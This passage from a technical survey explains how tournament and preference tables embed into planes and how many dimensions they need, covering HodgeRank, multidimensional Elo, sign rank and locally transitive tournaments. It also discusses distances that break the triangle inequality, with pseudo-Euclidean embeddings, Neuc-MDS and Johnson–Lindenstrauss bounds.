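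Because the planes are uncorrelated in this sense, at most one of them can be ordered, as Bertrand and colleagues prove. The rest are cyclic. An ordered plane can be rotated so that every item's second coordinate is positive. If two planes were ordered, multiplying each item's second coordinates in the two planes and adding up the products would give a positive number, but in the normal form this sum must be zero.

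In an experiment by Bertrand and colleagues, one plane predicted a mixture of transitive and cyclic comparisons barely better than a single score per item. They generated one table from single scores and another from a cyclic plane, averaged the two tables' log-odds, hid 20% of the pairs and predicted them. The mean squared error was 0.036 with single scores, 0.034 with one plane and 0.0025 with two planes, which correspond to typical misses of about 19, 18 and 5 percentage points.

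The axes of the plane have no meaning of their own, because rotating all the points together does not change the comparisons they represent. Readers have to interpret the plot using what they know about the items. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues embedded 800 simulated players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The first plane accounted for 90% of the variation in the results. A player's angle around the origin varied smoothly with its underlying tendency to cooperate. Seven policies formed a loop, including always cooperating, always defecting, and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Strang and colleagues embedded Pokémon, the creatures of a video game, using only the results of their battles, and found clusters that matched the creatures' types.

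### Separating the ranking from the cycle

There is a second way to take a table apart, which isolates the best single score first. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed it under the name of Hodge theory, a branch of geometry, and it has become known as HodgeRank. For a full table of n items, the score of an item is its average over its row, including the zero against itself:

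r(i) = (1/n) Σⱼ s(i, j).

The cyclic part is whatever the scores leave unexplained:

c(i, j) = s(i, j) − (r(i) − r(j)).

For the table with win rates of 73%, 73% and 60%, the averages are 0.468 for A, 0 for B and −0.468 for C:

| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.468 | 0.532 |
| A over C | 0.405 | 0.937 | −0.532 |

The score part alone predicts win rates of 61.5%, 61.5% and 71.8%, within 0.2 percentage points of the Bradley–Terry fit. In the cyclic part, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, although the table itself contains no cycle.

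An item's average score is its cross product with the centroid, the average position of all the points. If we shift the points so that the centroid lies at the origin, their cross products are the cyclic part. A triangle always contains its centroid, so the cyclic part of any three-item table is a cycle unless the points lie on a straight line, in which case it is zero.

The squared entries of the ranking part and the cyclic part add up to the squared entries of the whole table, so each part has a share of the total. The cyclic share measures how far the strengths depart from additivity. Jiang and colleagues treat the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is small, the ranking accounts for most of the data, and if it is large, there may be no reasonable ranking. But the cyclic share is 39% in the table above, which has a good ranking. It is only 3% in the table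 with the champion D, which has a real cycle, because D's large margins dominate the sum. A small share therefore does not guarantee that closely matched items have an order.

When some pairs have not been compared, the row averages no longer give the right scores. Jiang and colleagues instead choose the scores that minimise the squared difference between r(i) − r(j) and s(i, j), weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. Missing pairs can also hide cycles from a check on triples. If six items in a ring are compared only with their neighbours and each beats the next, they form a cycle, but no three of them have all been compared with one another. Jiang and colleagues split the remainder into a part due to such long cycles and a part that shows up in triples. When every pair has been compared, the whole remainder shows up in triples.

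Once the score is out of the way, planes can represent the cyclic part. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, built a rating system, multidimensional Elo, that gives each player an ordinary rating plus two or more coordinates. They tried it on eight Go programs, including two versions of AlphaGo, one guided by a network that evaluates positions (the value version) and one by a network that proposes moves (the policy version). Together with an older program, Zen, these two formed a cycle. The table shows how often the first program of each pair won, and what each system predicted:

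| Pair | Actual | Elo | Rating plus one plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong winner in two of the three matchups, while the rating with a plane gave the right one in all three. This close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rating with a plane uses 24 numbers to fit the 28 pairs that eight programs can form.

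Bertrand and colleagues object to subtracting the average score first, since the ranking in a game need not be additive. They apply the normal form directly to the log-odds. For the table with 73%, 73% and 60%, this takes two coordinates per item, while a rating plus a plane takes three. In their tests on a collection of games, the direct method predicted hidden results better than multidimensional Elo and used fewer numbers. However, their version of multidimensional Elo worked on win probabilities, and the original works on log-odds. Their version had a mean squared error of 0.0027 even on a table generated from single scores, which those scores alone would have fitted exactly on the log-odds scale. The tests therefore do not show whether separating the score first does any harm.

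## How many dimensions are needed, and what is lost with fewer?

The normal form has at most n/2 planes, so n items never need more than n dimensions, or n − 1 if n is odd. A particular table may need far fewer. The exact number is the table's rank, the smallest number of rows that can generate all the others by scaling and adding.

An exact embedding needs at least as many dimensions as the rank of the table. In a table built from d/2 planes, each entry is a sum of cross products, so every row is a weighted sum of the same d lists of numbers, the u and v coordinates of all the items. Only the weights differ between rows, so the rank cannot exceed d. The normal form uses exactly as many dimensions as the rank. A Bradley–Terry table has rank 2, since each row is a weighted sum of the list of item scores and a list of ones.

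An exact fit can take about twice as many coordinates as the table has pairs. About half of these coordinates are redundant, because rotating and stretching the planes in certain ways leaves every score unchanged. In general, for n models in d dimensions, nd − d(d + 1)/2 of the nd coordinates are independent. With four dimensions for the 427 models on the text leaderboard, 1,698 of the 1,708 coordinates are independent.

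Measured tables nearly always have the highest possible rank, whatever the true rank is, because sampling noise adds planes. If n closely matched items get m votes per pair, noise alone produces planes whose size in the normal form, ω, is up to about 4√(n/m). For 20 items and 100 votes per pair, that is about 1.8. The cycle of 60% majorities among A, B and C has an ω of only 0.70, so its plane could not be distinguished from noise in such a table, even if a test on those three pairs could detect the cycle.

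### When only the winners matter

An embedding that has to reproduce only the winner of each pair can use whatever strengths give the lowest rank. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) defines the sign rank of a table of plus and minus signs as the lowest rank of any table of real numbers with those signs. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) adapts the definition to tournaments by allowing only skew-symmetric tables.

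With four items, reproducing the strengths of preference can take more dimensions than reproducing only the winners. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C, D and every favourite wins 73% of the time, so that all six log-odds are 1. The matrix of log-odds has rank 4, but giving the items scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 reproduces all six winners. As Vadori and Savani note, a ranking without ties always has a sign rank of 2, the lowest possible.

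Rajkumar and colleagues ask which other tournaments fit into a plane. Their main tool is to reverse an item's arrow, so that (u, v) becomes (−u, −v). This turns the item's wins into losses and its losses into wins. If we reverse several arrows, only the results between reversed and unreversed items change, because the minus signs cancel between two reversed items. Reversing arrows doesn't change the number of dimensions, so if a tournament fits into d dimensions, every tournament we can reach from it by reversing arrows does too. Rajkumar and colleagues call such a family a flip class.

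A ranking and a cycle can belong to the same flip class. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, reversing both of B's results produces a cycle in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B.

The five-item table in the example of circular triads works the same way. Its results followed the ranking A, B, C, D, E except that E beat A, which gave it a coefficient of consistency of only 0.4. Reversing all of A's results turns it into the ranking B, C, D, A, E, with no exceptions. To embed the original tournament, we can place this ranking on the line v = 1 and then reverse A's arrow:

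| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | −1 |
| E | −2 | 1 |

A now scores 3 against B, 2 against C, 1 against D and −1 against E, as it should. Two coordinates per item are enough to represent the tournament, even though it looked badly inconsistent.

### Which tournaments fit into a plane

Rajkumar and colleagues prove that a tournament fits into a plane exactly when it is locally transitive. This means that for every item, the items it beats can be ranked among themselves, and so can the items that beat it. A tournament that fits into a plane must be locally transitive because the items that X beats all lie less than half a turn ahead of it, and within half a turn the angles put items in order. The same is true of the items behind X.

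For the other half, take a locally transitive tournament, pick any item X and reverse the arrows of all the items that X beats. The result is a ranking, for two reasons:

1. Every old cycle of three disappears. Neither the items X beats nor the remaining items contain a cycle, so each cycle has members in both groups, and reversing one or two members of a cycle of three always breaks it.
2. No new cycle of three appears. Reversal turns an ordered triple P, Q, R into a cycle only if the middle item, Q, is in one group and P and R are in the other. Suppose X beats Q but not P or R. Then Q beats R, R beats X and X beats Q, so P beats all three members of a cycle, which local transitivity forbids. If X instead beats P and R but not Q, then P, Q and X form a cycle, and all three beat R, which it also forbids.

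A ranking fits on a line in the plane, and reversing the same arrows back gives the embedding of the original tournament.

A random tournament is likely to meet this condition if it has few items and very unlikely to if it has many. An embedding in a plane puts each item on its own line through the origin. The lines can be arranged in (n − 1)! circular orders, and each item can sit at either end of its line. Rotating the whole picture by half a turn moves every item to the other end of its line but changes no result, so there are (n − 1)! × 2^(n−1) locally transitive tournaments, out of 2^(n(n−1)/2) in all. They include every tournament on three items, 75% of those on four, 37.5% on five and 0.24% on eight.

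### The smallest failure

The 25% of four-item tournaments that do not fit into a plane consist of a cycle of three and a fourth item that either beats all three or loses to all three. Rajkumar and colleagues show that every larger tournament that does not fit into a plane contains such a group of four. A leaderboard therefore needs at least four dimensions if one model beats all the others and some three of the others form a cycle.

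Choosing the strengths cleverly does not help. Number the items so that D is 1, A is 2, B is 3 and C is 4, and write a12 for the log-odds score of item 1 over item 2. The Pfaffian of a four-item table is

a12 a34 − a13 a24 + a14 a23.

Its square is the determinant of the table, so the rank is 4 unless the Pfaffian is zero. Suppose D beats everyone, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A:

| Term | Scores in it | Sign of the term |
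|---|---|---|
| a12 a34 | D over A (+), B over C (+) | positive |
| −a13 a24 | D over B (+), A over C (−) | positive |
| a14 a23 | D over C (+), A over B (+) | positive |

The sum of three positive numbers cannot be zero, so the rank is 4 whatever the strengths are. If D loses to everyone, all three terms are negative, so the rank is still 4. In a ranking, the middle term is negative and can cancel the other two, so the rank can be below 4. With Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the Pfaffian is 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 0. In the ranking whose favourites all win 73% of the time, the Pfaffian is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so that table has rank 4.

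How much a single plane loses depends on the strengths. If every log-odds value in the table with the champion D is 1 or −1, both of its planes have an ω of √3, so the best plane leaves half of the squared total unexplained. Several planes do equally well. One reproduces D's three wins exactly and shows A, B and C as tied. Another reproduces A's three results exactly and shows the other three pairs as tied. A single score per item does just as well, since a score of 1 for D and 0 for the rest also leaves half unexplained. One score plus one plane fits all six strengths exactly. The score accounts for D's wins, and the plane, with D at the origin, reproduces the cycle. This takes three coordinates per item, while two unrestricted planes take four.

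Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle that the planes cannot represent together with an item that beats every member of it. Vadori and Savani found this pattern of dominant items above a cycle among 20 players from AlphaStar, a project that trained programs to play StarCraft II. Seven players were in strict order at the top, followed by a cycle of 12 and then one player who lost to everyone. A single plane cannot reproduce who beat whom among these players.

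### How the requirement grows with more items

Rajkumar and colleagues show that some tournaments on n items need at least √n dimensions. They rely on a theorem by Jürgen Forster and Hans Ulrich Simon about tables of signs. Take the table of wins (1) and losses (−1) and find the ω of each of its planes. Each plane contributes the number 1 + ω² twice. An embedding in d dimensions that gets every winner right can exist only if

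d × (the sum of the d largest of these numbers) ≥ n².

The condition is hardest to meet when no plane is larger than the others. This happens when a champion that beats every item is added to a doubly regular tournament, in which every item beats the same number of others and every pair of items has the same number of opponents that both beat. The smallest doubly regular tournament is the cycle of three. With the champion included, every ω equals √(n − 1), so the condition becomes d × dn ≥ n², or d ≥ √n. This bound can be too low. For the cycle with its champion, n is 4 and the bound is 2, but 4 dimensions are needed. A separate argument by Rajkumar and colleagues shows that a champion above a doubly regular tournament of 11 items needs more than four dimensions. They suspect that seven items below the champion are already enough.

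An upper bound comes from counting the items that cause upsets. Choose a ranking, and count the items that beat at least one item ranked above them. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that 2(μ + 1) dimensions are enough, where μ is the smallest such count over all rankings and all tournaments in the flip class. They start with one plane that holds the ranking and add one more plane for each item that causes upsets:

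1. In the new plane, the item's arrow points along one axis.
2. The higher-ranked items that it beats share a point on the other axis, far enough out to outweigh the scores from the ranking.
3. Everything else sits at the origin and ties, so the new plane corrects this item's upsets and changes nothing else.

For the cycle with its champion, μ is 1 and the bound is 4, which is exactly the number of dimensions needed. The bound is useful only for tournaments close to a ranking or to another member of a ranking's flip class. If μ is n/2 or more, the bound exceeds the n dimensions that always suffice.

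Counting shows that most large tournaments are far from that easy case. The key is Warren's theorem, which limits how many patterns of plus and minus signs a set of polynomials can produce. Muravya, Bespalov and Vozianova (2026), in *Dimension Thresholds for Relative-Error Representations of Finite Metrics in Pseudo-Euclidean Spaces*, use it to bound dimensions for distances, and they state it in a form that suits tournaments too: m polynomials of degree at most 2 in N variables, with N no larger than m, produce at most (8em/N)^N patterns, where e is about 2.718. The argument then runs as follows:

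1. An embedding of n items in d dimensions has nd coordinates, so N = nd.
2. The score of each pair is a polynomial of degree 2 in these coordinates, and there are m = n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Substituting these values gives at most (4en/d)^(nd) patterns of winners.
4. There are 2^(n(n−1)/2) tournaments. If d dimensions are enough for all of them, then d × log₂(4en/d) must be at least (n − 1)/2.

If d is n/15, the left side is about 0.490n, which is too small once n reaches 50. Some tournaments therefore need more than n/15 dimensions, and because the two counts differ by an enormous factor, nearly all large tournaments do. For example, almost no tournament on 427 items fits into 28 dimensions. The √n bound is about 21 at that size, and it is stronger than the n/15 bound only below about 225 items.

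Alon and colleagues credit Noga Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl with the first proof, published in 1985, that tables with a high sign rank exist. Neither that proof nor the count above produces an example. In the 2016 version of their paper, Alon and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of an explicit N × N table with a sign rank significantly above √N.

They also show that checking small groups of items, which is enough to decide whether a plane suffices, is not enough for large dimensions. Some N × N tables of signs need √N dimensions, up to a logarithmic factor, even though no three of their columns display all eight possible sign patterns. These results carry over to tournaments because any table of signs can describe the results between two groups of items in a tournament, and the whole tournament needs at least as many dimensions as that table.

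### Allowing some wrong winners

Allowing some errors lowers the required dimension, but for a typical tournament it remains proportional to n. If a fit may get up to 10% of the pairs wrong, each pattern of winners it can produce covers at most 2^(0.469 × n(n−1)/2) tournaments instead of one. Multiplying the earlier count by this factor roughly halves the required dimension, to about n/32. With 427 items, a fit needs at least 14 dimensions to get 90% of the winners right for most tournaments.

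Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, allow errors in a different way. Each column's vector is fixed, but a row's vector may change with the weights given to the columns. For every choice of weights, the row's errors may make up at most a set share of the total weight. Random n × n tables still need a dimension of order n/log² n under this rule.

A Hadamard table, whose rows are all orthogonal to one another, needs at least √n dimensions for a perfect fit, where n is the number of rows. This was the first explicit proof of such a high requirement. If a fixed share of errors is allowed, the required dimension grows more slowly than any power of n. The structure that makes these tables hard to fit exactly also makes them easy to approximate, whereas a random table has no structure to exploit.

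### What real tournaments need

Human comparisons are much more orderly than random ones. Rajkumar and colleagues examined 114 tournaments with 5 to 23 items from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data that includes election ballots and people's choices among kinds of sushi and cars. Two thirds of them (76) were locally transitive and so fit into a plane, which random tournaments of the larger sizes would almost never do. The 76 include any tournaments that are plain rankings, which need only one score per item, so we can't tell from this figure how often a plane captures a genuine cycle.

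The remaining 38 need at least four dimensions. The condition from Forster and Simon's theorem gave a lower bound of only 2 for them, because it is weak when one plane is much larger than the rest, as in a tournament close to a ranking. For those with up to nine items, Rajkumar and colleagues also computed the upper bound by brute-force search, and it was always 4 or 6. Those with an upper bound of 4 need exactly four dimensions.

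### The best fit with fewer planes

Suppose a table needs more planes than we want to use. Strang and colleagues point out that the best choice, by total squared error, is to keep the planes with the largest ω and drop the others. This follows from the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which makes the same guarantee for principal component analysis. If we keep r planes, the unexplained share of the squared total is

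(ω²ᵣ₊₁ + ω²ᵣ₊₂ + …) / (ω²₁ + ω²₂ + …).

In the earlier example, where a champion wins 90% of the time against each member of a cycle of 60% majorities, the two values of ω are 3.81 and 0.70. Dropping the second plane leaves 0.49/15.0, or 3.3%, of the sum of squares unexplained.

Tables of results from structured games can often be approximated with far fewer dimensions. Strang and colleagues analysed Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with one card per player, using players whose strategies were close to optimal. With a deck of three cards, three planes were enough to explain 90% of the results. With 13 cards the game had 26 times as many states, but five planes were enough. In a version of Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 75 troops among three zones, which gives 2,926 possible allocations. Three planes explained about 80% of the results, six about 90% and twelve at least 95%.

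A good score on this measure does not protect the winners, however. Squared error gives the most weight to one-sided contests, so a small adjustment there can be worth a reversed result in a close one. Take a table whose winners follow the ranking A, B, C, D exactly. The first column of percentages gives the true chance that the first item of each pair wins. The next two give the predictions of the best plane and of the best single score per item, both fitted to the log-odds by least squares:

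| Pair | True | One plane | One score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 47% | 52% |
| A over C | 73% | 77% | 69% |
| A over D | 82% | 78% | 86% |
| B over C | 82% | 78% | 67% |
| B over D | 73% | 77% | 85% |
| C over D | 88% | 88% | 73% |

The plane leaves 2.5% of the squared total unexplained, but it wrongly puts B ahead of A at the top of the ranking. The single scores leave 22% unexplained but get all six winners right. A developer who needed calibrated probabilities would choose the plane here, but the scores are better for picking the best item.

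No log-odds score in the fitted table can be off by more than the largest ω among the dropped planes. Here that is 0.51, so the table still shows the right winner wherever the favourite's true win rate is above about 63%. Only A over B, at 55%, is below that threshold. In the example with the 90% champion, the limit is 0.70. D's wins, with log-odds of 2.20, are certain to be preserved, but the cycle's wins have log-odds of only 0.41, and the best plane shows all three as ties.

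Vadori and Savani prove that any ranking method that relies on the leading parts of the normal form can fail even when the table is a perfect ranking. The table's ordered plane can predict the wrong winner for some pairs, and in rare cases the normal form has only cyclic planes. The ranked part of multidimensional Elo can also contradict the true ranking.

They transform the strengths before fitting. Any increasing function that treats wins and losses symmetrically doesn't change who wins, and one that flattens large values stops the one-sided contests from dominating the fit. The extreme version replaces every log-odds score in the table above with 1 or −1. The best plane then gives each favourite a score of 0.85 or 1.21, so it predicts all six winners correctly. This loses the actual strengths, and a second function has to convert the scores back into probabilities. Vadori and Savani train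 a neural network to find the planes and the conversion functions together, with a penalty for predicting the wrong winner.

They compared this with other methods on tables of 50 to 100 players or strategies from several games. Each cell gives the share of pairs with the right winner:

| Game | Elo | Normal form, three planes | Fit that penalises wrong winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 86% | 92% | 95% |
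| Connect Four | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Go on a small board | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| Kuhn poker | 81% | 92% | 96% |

Six coordinates per item were enough to get most winners right, and the penalty removed between a third and a little over half of the remaining errors. The comparison slightly favours the new method because it can add a ranking to its three planes when the items do not all lie on one cycle, though Vadori and Savani say that in most of these games they do. The new method also takes longer to compute. In a smaller test on 25 Kuhn poker strategies, it found three planes that reproduced every winner, while the three largest planes of the normal form did not. Since three planes were enough in that test, the normal form's errors came from what it minimises.

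## What happens when distances break the triangle inequality?

When judges rate how different pairs of items are, such as answers, concepts or people's values, the ratings form a symmetric table with zeros on the diagonal. If the ratings break the triangle inequality, no arrangement of points in Euclidean space can reproduce them exactly, however many dimensions it has.

### Do judgments of similarity behave like distances?

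In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that judgments of similarity often violate the triangle inequality. His best-known example, based on one by William James, compares countries. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The direct distance from Jamaica to Russia therefore seems longer than the route through Cuba.

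Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of positions in a space. In one version of his model, the ratio model, the similarity of two items is the weight of their shared features divided by the sum of that weight and a fraction of the weight of the features that only one of them has. Suppose Jamaica has the feature "Caribbean", Russia has "communist", Cuba has both, all features weigh the same, and the fraction is one half. Cuba then has a similarity of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3, to both Jamaica and Russia, while Jamaica and Russia have a similarity of 0. If dissimilarity is 1 minus similarity, the three dissimilarities are 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which have the same proportions as the ratings of 1, 1 and 3 for the recipe in prose, the recipe in verse and the poem about the sea.

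Tversky was careful about how much such examples prove, because many rating scales have no true zero. On such a scale, a rating of 4 need not mean twice the difference of a rating of 2. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 violate the triangle inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it. Ratings therefore cannot refute the inequality if adding a constant to all of them leaves their meaning unchanged.

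Adding a large enough constant to every distance can remove violations of the triangle inequality. Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, therefore tested it together with segmental additivity, the rule that distances along a straight segment add up. A constant cannot make the data fit both rules. If B lies on the segment between A and C, the route through B gains the constant twice and the direct distance gains it only once, so they no longer match. The studies used house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms varying in two attributes that people perceive separately. In ratings, classification, inference and recognition errors, items that differed in both attributes were further apart than the two rules together allow. Ordinary space obeys both rules, so it cannot fit such data exactly. The result does not show which rule fails.

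Similarity can also depend on direction. Tversky reports that people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. In Tversky's main model, the contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A),

where A and B are the feature sets of a and b, f measures the weight of a set of features, and θ, α and β are constants. The three terms cover the shared features, those that only a has and those that only b has. If the weights of separate features add up, subtracting the same formula with a and b swapped gives

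S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) × (f(B) − f(A)).

If α is larger than β, the less prominent item is more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. This asymmetry is a difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so one number per item can represent it and it cannot form a cycle. Distances cannot represent it because they are the same in both directions. A practical approach is to average the similarities in the two directions, embed the averages as distances, and model the differences separately.

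### Distances of 1, 1 and 5

Suppose A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. For distances, distortion is the smallest number D for which, after we rescale the whole drawing, every distance comes out between its true value and D times its true value. In ordinary space D must be at least 2.5 here:

1. The drawn distance from A to C is at least 5.
2. The drawn distances from A to B and from B to C are at most D each.
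3. The triangle inequality requires 5 ≤ D + D, so D ≥ 2.5.

Points at 0, 2.5 and 5 on a line reach this limit, with distances of 2.5, 2.5 and 5. The argument uses only the triangle inequality, so adding dimensions or switching to another geometry that obeys the inequality does not help.

A pseudo-Euclidean space with one positive and one negative coordinate reproduces the distances exactly. Its squared distance is the squared difference in the first coordinate minus the squared difference in the second:

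| | Positive coordinate | Negative coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 | √5.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | √5.25 |

The squared distance from A to B is 6.25 − 5.25 = 1, as is the squared distance from B to C. The squared distance from A to C is 25 − 0 = 25. The negative coordinate reduces B's distance to A and C without changing the distance between A and C. Special relativity uses the same geometry, with time as the negative coordinate.

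Any symmetric table with a zero diagonal has an exact embedding of this kind. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma Beyond Euclidean Geometry*, give the standard recipe:

1. Square the distances.
2. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, add the average of the whole table, and multiply the result by −1/2. The new table contains the inner products of the points, measured from their centroid.
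3. Find the eigenvalues of the new table. Each nonzero eigenvalue gives one coordinate, which is its eigenvector multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's size. The coordinate counts positively if the eigenvalue is positive and negatively if it is negative.

For distances of 1, 1 and 5, the eigenvalues are 12.5, 0 and −3.5, and the recipe returns the points in the table, shifted so that their centroid is at the origin. A table of distances fits exactly into ordinary space only if it has no negative eigenvalues. The distances do not completely determine the inner products, which change when the origin moves. Centring is a natural choice because it gives the smallest table of inner products that fits the distances, by any measure of size that rotations leave unchanged, according to *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (2026).

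Even when the fit is exact, two different points can have a squared distance of zero, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1), or a negative one. The midpoint between A and C is (0, √5.25), and its squared distance from B is −5.25. A new answer at that midpoint would have no meaningful distance from B, so methods that search for the nearest item or average a group of items need care.

### Repairs that stay in ordinary space

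The usual alternative is to change the distances until they fit into ordinary space. Here are four ways to do it for the three items:

| Repair | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Add 3 to every distance | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Add 7 to every squared distance | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Replace each distance with the shortest route | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drop the negative coordinate | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

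All four give the same drawing apart from scale, three evenly spaced points on a line, with a distortion of 2.5. Their differences appear in larger tables.

Adding a constant keeps the order of the distances, but the constant must be at least as large as the biggest violation, here 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, so one bad triple can determine it for the whole table. If one triple in a table of hundreds of items needs a constant of 50, all the distances become nearly equal. A table that satisfies the triangle inequality may still not fit into ordinary space, so Deng and colleagues add the constant to the squared distances instead. They prove that twice the size of the most negative eigenvalue, which is 7 in the example, is always enough to make the table fit. If each point becomes a ball with a radius of √7/2, the original distance is the length of the straight line that touches two balls and passes between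 them. Subtracting the stored constant from the squared distances recovers the original table exactly, at least until the next step compresses the points.

The shortest-route repair assumes that the small distances are right and the large ones are wrong. In the example it changes only the distance from A to C, which may be the one the judges were surest of. If a judge mistakenly rates two unrelated items as nearly identical, this creates a shortcut that shrinks many other distances.

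The repaired table may not fit into ordinary space either. Suppose one item is 1 away from each of three others, which are all 2 apart. The shortest routes are already in the table, so the repair changes nothing. But in ordinary space the first item would have to be the midpoint between each pair of the others, and no point is the midpoint of all three sides of a triangle. The best drawing has a distortion of about 1.15. This is common in practice. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the distances between them obeyed the triangle inequality, but 454 of the eigenvalues were negative.

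Rank-order scaling, also called non-metric scaling, uses only the order of the distances. It finds an increasing function of the ratings and a set of points whose distances match the function's values as closely as possible. This suits ratings without a true zero. But the order alone can never rule out ordinary space, because adding a large enough constant to the squared distances makes any table fit without changing their order. With n items this may take n − 1 dimensions, and the points may all be nearly the same distance apart. A good fit in few dimensions is informative, but drawing A, B and C at equal intervals along a line puts the distances in the right order without showing that the distance from A to C was five times the others.

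Another approach treats the violations as mistakes in a few places. Fomin, Golovach and colleagues (2025), in *When Distances Lie*, ask whether a table of distances can be made to fit exactly into a given number of dimensions by deleting a limited number of items and correcting a limited number of distances. In their nine-point example, deleting one point and correcting two squared distances, from 7 to 1 and from 11 to 5, leaves eight points that fit on a square grid in the plane.

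Finding the smallest set of items to delete is NP-hard even when the remaining items only have to fit on a line, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Correcting the fewest distances is also NP-hard. Fomin and colleagues give a faster randomized method that deletes at most twice as many items as necessary. Its running time doubles with each extra dimension but grows only moderately with the number of items.

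Nearly every human rating contains some noise, so it is unrealistic to assume that everything else in the table is exactly right. Deleting Cuba also treats it as a mistake. If people really do see Cuba as similar to both Jamaica and Russia, deleting it removes the item that the other two have in common.

### Keeping the negative coordinates

Classical scaling, the standard method for embedding a table of distances in k dimensions, keeps the k largest positive eigenvalues and drops the rest, including all the negative ones. As a result, its error first falls and then rises as k increases. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2024) call this the dimensionality paradox in *Neuc-MDS*.

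The reason is that dropped eigenvalues of opposite signs partly cancel. Deng, Gao and their colleagues show that the total squared error in the squared distances, counting each pair in both directions, is at least four times

(sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues) + (square of their sum).

Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 2 and −3:

| Eigenvalues kept | Sum of squares dropped | Square of the sum dropped | Total |
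|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| 10 and 2 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 10 and −3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Going from one dimension to two makes classical scaling worse, because 2 was offsetting part of the −3. Neuc-MDS chooses the eigenvalues that minimise the total, whatever their signs, so it would keep 10 and −3. The calculation is fast once the eigenvalues are known. In tests on ten data sets, Neuc-MDS had a lower squared error than classical scaling, and its error did not rise with more dimensions.

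The total used to choose the eigenvalues leaves out a third error term, which was sometimes large in the tests, so the chosen eigenvalues are not always the best ones. Deng and colleagues (2025) also point out that a low total error does not guarantee a low error for any single pair. If the table's entries are random, the error stays large for any choice of eigenvalues unless the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of items. With that many dimensions, the error of Neuc-MDS falls towards zero, while that of classical scaling rises and levels off.

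### What can dimension reduction promise?

For points that already lie in ordinary space, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 gives a guarantee for every pair. As the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states it, a map into d dimensions exists that keeps every squared distance among n points within a factor of 1 − ε to 1 + ε whenever

d ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

The number of dimensions needed does not depend on how many the points had originally. For a million points and an error of 20%, 3,189 dimensions are enough. The formula is of little use for small collections. For 427 items at the same error it gives 1,398 dimensions, although any 427 points fit exactly into 426. Even at an error of 50% it gives 291.

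A random projection can approximately preserve the distances between all pairs of n points. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones with random weights, and the new squared distance behaves like an average over all the new coordinates. The chance that its error exceeds ε shrinks exponentially as coordinates are added. The number of pairs grows only with the square of n, so a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of n can keep the error within ε for every pair at once.

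Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, determined the number of dimensions needed in the worst case, up to a constant factor. It is the smallest of the original dimension, n − 1 and ln(2 + ε²n)/ε². The third term is smaller than the classic ln(n)/ε² when the permitted error ε is so small that ε²n is far below n. Jain repeatedly halves the number of dimensions with a random process that stops changing a pair's distance once that distance has drifted to a set limit. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found the central construction in response to Jain's prompts.

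None of this applies directly to a table that breaks the triangle inequality, because the table has no points in ordinary space to project. Deng and colleagues therefore take the exact pseudo-Euclidean embedding and project the positive and negative coordinates separately. Each part keeps its squared distances to within a factor of 1 ± ε. But the squared distance in the table is the difference between the two parts, while the errors can add up. The relative error for a pair is therefore at most ε × C, where

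C = (positive part + negative part) / |positive part − negative part|.

For the pair A–C in the example, the factor C is 25/25 = 1, so the guarantee is as good as in ordinary space. For A–B, it is (6.25 + 5.25)/1 = 11.5, so with ε = 0.1 the squared distance of 1 could come out anywhere between −0.15 and 2.15. Different coordinates would not help, because distances computed from the positive part alone obey the triangle inequality. By the argument that gave a distortion of 2.5, the larger of the positive parts for A–B and B–C must be at least 6.25, so the corresponding negative part must be at least 5.25.

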